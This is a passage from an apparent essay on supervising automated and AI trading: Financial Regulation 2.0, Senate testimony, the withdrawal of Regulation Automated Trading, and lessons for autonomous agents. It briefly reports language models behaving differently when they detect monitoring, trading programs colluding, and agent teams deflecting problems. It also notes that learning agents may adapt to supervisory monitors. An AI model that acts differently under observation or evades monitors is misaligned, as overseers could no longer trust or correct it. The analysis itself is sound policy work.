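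Their behaviour is also hard to predict. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the transcript of a May panel, Thierry Foucault of HEC Paris describes experiments with programs that learned to set prices as market makers. The programs tended to settle on prices that were not fully competitive. When Foucault and his colleagues changed the smallest permitted price step, economic theory failed to predict how the programs would respond. This supports the complexity premise more directly than the Facebook case does, because the researchers had designed the whole market.

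Goldstein thinks such findings apply well to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person in an experiment, doesn't know that it is in a laboratory. This is reasonable for a Q-learning table but doubtful for agents built on large language models. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, cites tests in which such models behaved differently when they detected signs of monitoring, and research that found less coordination among language models than among Q-learning programs. Even if the algorithm is realistic, the laboratory market may not be, because real firms replace their programs and people with other sources of information trade alongside them.

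Brunnermeier worries more about the traders whose buying might otherwise stop a fall in prices. If they can't understand why AI traders have moved a price, they will hesitate to bet that it will recover. In the Flash Crash, traders other than HFTs and market makers absorbed most of the selling, so their hesitation could matter a great deal. Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario that regulators should prepare for, and thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

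### Shared models and crowded trades

AI might also recreate the crowding of 2007 across many more firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) examined AI in the financial system. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank warned that firms using similar models and data were more likely to take similar positions and so amplify shocks. It also said that better risk management and more personalised strategies from AI could reduce herding.

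In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that AI trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Both warnings are about possible risks, not a crash that AI agents have already caused.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of teaching slides from the London School of Economics, Danielsson (2026) explains how shared models could do this. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so most banks and funds will probably rely on the same ones and see the same risk at the same moment. When a shock arrives, each firm can stay in the market or run by selling assets and withdrawing loans. If the others are going to run, a firm loses less by running first. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved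 early and lost little, while Credit Suisse was among the slowest and lost $5.5 billion.

Danielsson expects AI to shorten such a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. If he is right, the speed premise would apply to bank funding as well as to trading. But if the AI systems classify a shock as manageable, they will stay in the market and may even buy, which would steady it. Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model to show how AI could worsen a crisis, but the model contains no observations of one.

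Foucault doubts that AI will necessarily make traders more alike. He told the Atlanta panel that one online marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets, and firms that run the same algorithm on different data may get different signals. This is a fair objection to the idea that firms using the same model must end up with the same portfolio. But varied data protect a market only if they lead firms to hold different assets. The funds of 2007 guarded their strategies closely and still ended up with similar holdings, because many were exploiting the same patterns in share prices.

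Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT research fellow, was more pessimistic on the same panel. In his simulation, a market began to move in step once adaptive AI programs that could observe the whole market made up about 6 per cent of it. He called the work experimental and didn't explain the programs' rules in enough detail to show whether 6 per cent would be a meaningful threshold on a real exchange.

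Kedrosky gives a more modest example from live trading. On prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gamblers were overpaying for bets that a public figure would say particular words. About two hours after the Wall Street Journal reported this, many newly written AI programs began betting the other way, and the easy profits disappeared. The programs had herded, but their herding corrected a mispricing. Researchers can't easily look for the same behaviour in share or futures markets because, as Goldstein points out, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

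## How he would supervise automated markets, and what carries over to other autonomous systems

A regulator who inspects trading firms one at a time will miss harm caused by interactions between programs that each work as intended. Kirilenko and Lo therefore call for redesigning financial regulation and supervising the whole market continuously. Their four principles, called Financial Regulation 2.0, take up about a page of their 2013 article. They drafted no rules, so what each principle would require in practice is partly open to interpretation.

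### Financial Regulation 2.0

Regulation should be systems-engineered, because most financial rules will eventually become computer code. Regulators would treat a market as one system of software, hardware and people, and borrow methods from transport, manufacturing and nuclear power. For example, an exchange that wanted to change its opening auction might have to test the new version with traders' order-sending programs, at far more than the expected load. Such a test could have exposed the software loop that delayed the start of Facebook's trading on Nasdaq.

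Supervision should be safeguards-heavy, because people can hardly exercise judgement at the speed of live trading. Automatic checks would operate at several levels. A trading firm might limit the size of each order, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades might limit its total position, and the exchange might reject orders at implausible prices. Knight Capital built up its ruinous positions in 2012 with no cap on volume, and a second layer of checks is meant to compensate for that kind of missing limit.

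Transparency-rich regulation would open financial products and services to continuous audits by the regulator's own "bots". Kirilenko and Lo describe a manipulation case that shows why people can't do this work unaided. A trader offered 1,000 shares at $101.34 when the best bid was $101.27, then placed eleven buy orders that pushed the best bid up to $101.33. Somebody bought the shares, and the trader cancelled the buy orders. The scheme raised about $70 more than selling at the original bid would have. It took 839 milliseconds, too fast for anyone watching a screen to catch, but a program could search for the same pattern in every share, every day.

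Ideally, regulators and perhaps the public would also receive the source code that implements each rule, every later version, and the data used to test it. This seems to mean the code a firm uses to comply with a regulation, such as a check on order size, and not necessarily its whole trading strategy.

Finally, regulation should be platform-neutral. A rule might require every firm to be able to cancel all its orders within a second, but it would not name the software or hardware for doing so. Naming them would lock in outdated technology and protect established firms from newcomers.

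Kirilenko and Lo cite legal entity identifiers as evidence that their principles are achievable. These machine-readable codes identify each party to a financial transaction, so a program can add up a firm's positions across many markets. They are a limited precedent, because an identifier reveals no trade secrets. The principles also sometimes conflict, since each new layer of safeguards adds software and therefore more unforeseen interactions.

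### Why not ban fast trading, or tax it?

Politicians and regulators proposed simpler measures, and Kirilenko and Lo found some merit in each. Banning high-frequency traders (HFTs) might make markets more orderly for a while, but exchanges had come to depend on them for liquidity. Making HFTs register as designated market makers would stop them from leaving when liquidity was most needed, but the extra costs would drive some out altogether. Timed auctions would match orders at fixed intervals. Most exchanges that once worked this way had switched to continuous trading, which suggests that customers preferred it.

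A small tax on every financial transaction could take most of a market maker's profit. An E-mini contract was worth about $55,000 in May 2010, so a tax of 0.01 per cent on each trade would have cost about $11 for a purchase and a sale. A market maker who earned one tick, or $12.50, would have kept $1.50. Banks that sell options must keep trading to hedge their own risk, and Kirilenko and Lo think even a small tax would make this impractical. Trading can also move abroad, as it did when Sweden taxed it in the 1980s.

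They conclude that all these proposals treat symptoms of an underlying problem, which is that regulation has not kept up with technology. That criticism fits the ban, which would have done nothing about the forced selling of August 2007, but it is less fair to timed auctions. If every order has to wait for the next auction, arriving a microsecond early usually earns nothing, so auctions would remove much of the reason to compete on speed. The trading pauses that Kirilenko later recommended also end in an auction.

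### Registering traders and examining the winners

In his 2014 testimony to the US Senate, Kirilenko proposed that automated traders register with the regulator, much as floor traders once did. The requirement would cover any firm that had computers beside the exchange's and sent more than a small number of messages. Registered firms would have to keep records and maintain safeguards, but would not need a minimum amount of capital. Registration would give investigators more information after the next crash.

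Terrence Duffy, CME's chairman, testified at the same hearing that registration would add no information (Senate Agriculture Committee, *High Frequency and Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, 2015). CME already identified the trader behind every order, marked the orders that came from automated systems, and made the data available to the CFTC.

Duffy was probably right about who had traded. But an exchange's records don't show how a firm tested its program, or what the firm was doing on other exchanges at the same time. The CFTC also had trouble using the data it could get. Vincent McGonagle, who ran its market oversight division, told the senators that trade and order data arrived a day late and that the division wanted more detailed message data. The division had 109 staff to oversee 40 registered trading venues and other bodies, compared with about 126 staff for 16 exchanges in 2011.

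Duffy also warned that imposing CME's risk controls on every participant would be extraordinarily expensive for small ones, such as farmers hedging their crops. This is a reasonable objection to a universal rule, but Kirilenko's definition would exclude a farmer who trades a few times a year.

Kirilenko also asked regulators to find out why competition had not eroded the profits of the leading HFTs. He wrote that the reasons might be benign, but that regulators should not assume so. Duffy replied that these firms keep bid–offer spreads narrow, which makes hedging cheaper. Kirilenko accepted that small investors benefit, but thought that pension funds making large trades may pay more. He told the committee that further research was needed to establish how much more.

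### Why an average misleads

Kirilenko also wanted exchanges to publish their latency, with separate figures for submitting, changing, canceling and executing orders. Traders would learn little from a single average, like the 3 milliseconds in his example.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every message on that exchange takes either 100 microseconds or 25 milliseconds, the two extremes he gave. To average 3 milliseconds, about 88 per cent of messages must take 100 microseconds and 12 per cent must take 25 milliseconds. No message takes 3. Here is how that exchange compares with one where every message takes exactly 3 milliseconds:

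| | Steady exchange | Erratic exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Median delay | 3 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Delay for the slowest tenth of messages | 3 ms | 25 ms |
| Chance that a sell order overtakes a cancellation sent 1 ms earlier | 0% | about 10% |

The last row assumes that one message's delay doesn't affect another's. A supervisor who saw only the averages would think the exchanges equally good, but on the erratic one, a market maker who sends a cancellation in time still ends up buying about one time in ten. The slow messages may also cluster in the busiest minutes, when traders most need to cancel, and a daily average would hide that too.

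A supervisor therefore needs to see the whole range of delays, minute by minute. Kirilenko told the senators that latency "is not a number" but a distribution. In his written recommendation, however, he asked only for periodic "indicators", which an exchange could provide as another set of averages. His measurements were also preliminary, so one reason to publish the figures is to find out whether he was right.

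Duffy said that CME had reduced its delays from minutes to microseconds and had not announced each improvement. Senators were worried about a different delay, between when traders learned that their own orders had gone through and when the public found out. Duffy denied that this gave anyone an advantage, because each CME contract trades in only one place. But he conceded that a trader could use the head start in another market, and arbitrage programs profit from such links between markets.

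Kirilenko's interest in latency also made him wary of popular plans to slow trading. One plan would require traders to leave each quote in place for a minimum time. That would hinder spoofers, but it would also prevent a slow market maker from withdrawing its bid in a falling market, so a faster firm could sell to it. He warned that a well-intentioned measure could give the firms it was meant to restrain "yet another advantage".

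### When to stop the market

CME paused trading for five seconds during the Flash Crash, but only when the order book was almost empty. Kirilenko recommended pausing earlier and for more reasons: when an exchange receives too many messages or takes too long to process them, or when prices move too fast. Trading would then restart with an auction, as it did in 2010.

CME already had part of this. Duffy's *Written Testimony* (2014) lists velocity logic, which stops trading after a rapid price move, and limits on order size and each firm's message rate. Kirilenko's other two triggers would stop the whole market because of the load on its computers, whereas CME's message limits block the sender.

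When an exchange is overloaded with messages, blocking the sender is sometimes enough. In the autumn of 2019, the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. Commissioner Rostin Behnam recalled in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) that the exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. A general pause makes more sense when the load comes from everyone at once.

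Kirilenko acknowledged that pauses have drawbacks but did not estimate how large they are. Hedgers can't trade during a pause, and traders in related markets lose a price they rely on. False alarms could also be frequent. If a trigger checked the market every second for six and a half hours and was wrong once in 10,000 checks, it would cause more than two needless pauses a day. A trigger based on message load would also let people cause a halt for profit. These problems might be manageable with the right thresholds, but he did not propose any.

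### The fate of Regulation Automated Trading

The CFTC was already consulting on similar ideas when Kirilenko testified. In September 2013 it had asked for comments on 23 possible measures, including publishing execution speeds. *Testimony of Vincent McGonagle* (2014) reports that some respondents feared a "race to the bottom" without minimum standards, because a firm that adopted a safety check on its own would be slower than its rivals. This supports Kirilenko's view that competition discourages safeguards and is a good argument for a common rule.

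In December 2015 the CFTC published a proposal for such a rule, Regulation Automated Trading, which its commissioners had unanimously approved. It would have required risk controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. Certain automated traders would have had to register and to hand over their source code without a subpoena. The industry objected strongly, above all to handing over the code. A revised version in November 2016 reduced the three levels of control to two, but the opposition continued.

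The commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal in 2020, and specifically rejected both the registration requirement and access to source code without a subpoena. Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, argued that a fixed list of controls would have locked in the technology of 2015. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the demand for source code "likely unconstitutional". Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, replied that complaints about a few provisions were no reason to discard the rest.

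By Kirilenko's reasoning, the loss of routine access to code matters less than the fight over it suggests. A regulator can't predict from one program's code how it will interact with programs the regulator hasn't seen, and code is even less useful for predicting what a learning agent will do. The CFTC can still subpoena code after an incident. The loss of registration is more serious, because registration would have given the regulator a direct way to make trading firms keep records and maintain safeguards.

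A narrower rule took its place in December 2020. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) report that it passed 4–1, with Behnam dissenting. As the CFTC (2020) summarises them, its three "risk principles" require exchanges to:

- adopt rules for traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading;
- apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade;
- promptly notify the CFTC of any significant disruption.

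An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed". Behnam had complained that the proposed version was three sentences long and required nothing new of exchanges. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, supported the final rule as "an incremental step".

The rule's flexibility suits a fast-changing market, but making each exchange responsible for itself leaves the links between markets largely unsupervised. Kirilenko told the Senate committee that the biggest danger lay in these links, because they can spread the effects of one trade very quickly. He said that individual exchanges already understood some of their own problems.

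Exchanges had to comply with the principles by July 2021, and these still appear to be the CFTC's main rules on electronic trading risks in 2026. The current chairman, Michael Selig, favours principles-based regulation (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda*), so something like Regulation Automated Trading is unlikely to return soon.

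The CFTC has begun to consider AI agents but has not yet announced rules for them. It held a public forum on 28 October 2026 to discuss, among other things, which requirements apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, but the agenda included no regulatory decisions (EconoTimes, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum*, 2026). Selig asked who is accountable for such software, and gave the example of a refrigerator that invests its owner's cryptocurrency (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He has also said that the agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*), which sounds much like the regulator's bots that Kirilenko and Lo imagined in 2013.

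### Lessons for other autonomous systems

Kirilenko and Lo applied ideas from nuclear power and transport to finance, but did not suggest applying ideas from finance to other fields. The lessons here for AI agents in general are therefore inferences from their work. A futures exchange is also unusually easy to supervise. Every trade in a contract passes through one venue and is timed by one clock, the log is complete, and the exchange can halt trading safely.

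**Testing should cover the whole system as well as its parts.** Two studies from November 2026 support this for AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Testing each agent alone would have missed this. But an agent that stops checking is no longer doing its own job well, so this isn't quite the kind of failure Kirilenko describes.

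Agents that draw on a shared resource, such as a fixed amount of computing time, could come closer. If each agent reserved more time than its user needed in case the others did the same, each would protect its own user but leave the group worse off. Similarly, the hedge funds of August 2007 each protected themselves in ways that hurt the others. A single agent could divide the time fairly, but that would hardly work in a market, where buyers and sellers want opposite things. It may be more practical to make someone responsible for the whole system than to rely on the participants to watch one another.

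Markets are only a partial model for such tests. Trading programs affect one another through a few standard types of message, so an exchange can test a new program by replaying a recorded day with it added, although the recorded traders won't react to it. AI agents can exchange free text, files and working code, so no test could cover more than a small share of the possible combinations.

Other autonomous systems should also have automatic stops, but markets are a poor model for designing them. An exchange can stop everyone at once, and most traders lose only a little time. AI agents may run on many companies' computers with no common switch, and stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's records could do more harm than letting it finish. Designers would need to decide in advance where an agent can safely stop and how its work restarts, as markets do by reopening with an auction. Kirilenko's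 less familiar triggers may carry over better than price limits, because most systems have no price to watch but almost any network can count messages and measure how long it takes to answer them.

**Supervisors need records that let them reconstruct events.** Duffy told the senators that CME had broken down every trade of the Flash Crash within three hours and given the results to the CFTC that night. The Securities and Exchange Commission still lacked the equivalent two months later, he said, because the stock exchanges had no consolidated record. Markets are therefore a good model for record-keeping only where one venue keeps the log. AI agents are more like the stock exchanges, because their records are split among companies. If two companies' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds and their agents respond within 10, the combined log can show a reply before the message that prompted it. Shared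 clocks would help, and so would an identifier, modeled on the legal entity identifier, that links each agent to the person or firm responsible for it. Full logs would be harder to justify than they are in a market, though, because the log of an agent that handles somebody's email would contain far more private information than prices and quantities.

**Supervisors need machine tools wherever agents act faster than people can read their logs.** Market supervisors have a head start because exchanges send the CFTC data every day and the law defines offences, such as spoofing, that a program can look for. Supervisors of other AI agents would first have to obtain the data and decide which patterns should concern them. A program that can also halt other agents becomes part of the system it monitors. Learning agents might adapt to it, as Goldstein's simulated traders adapted to one another, so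 supervisors would have to test it alongside them.
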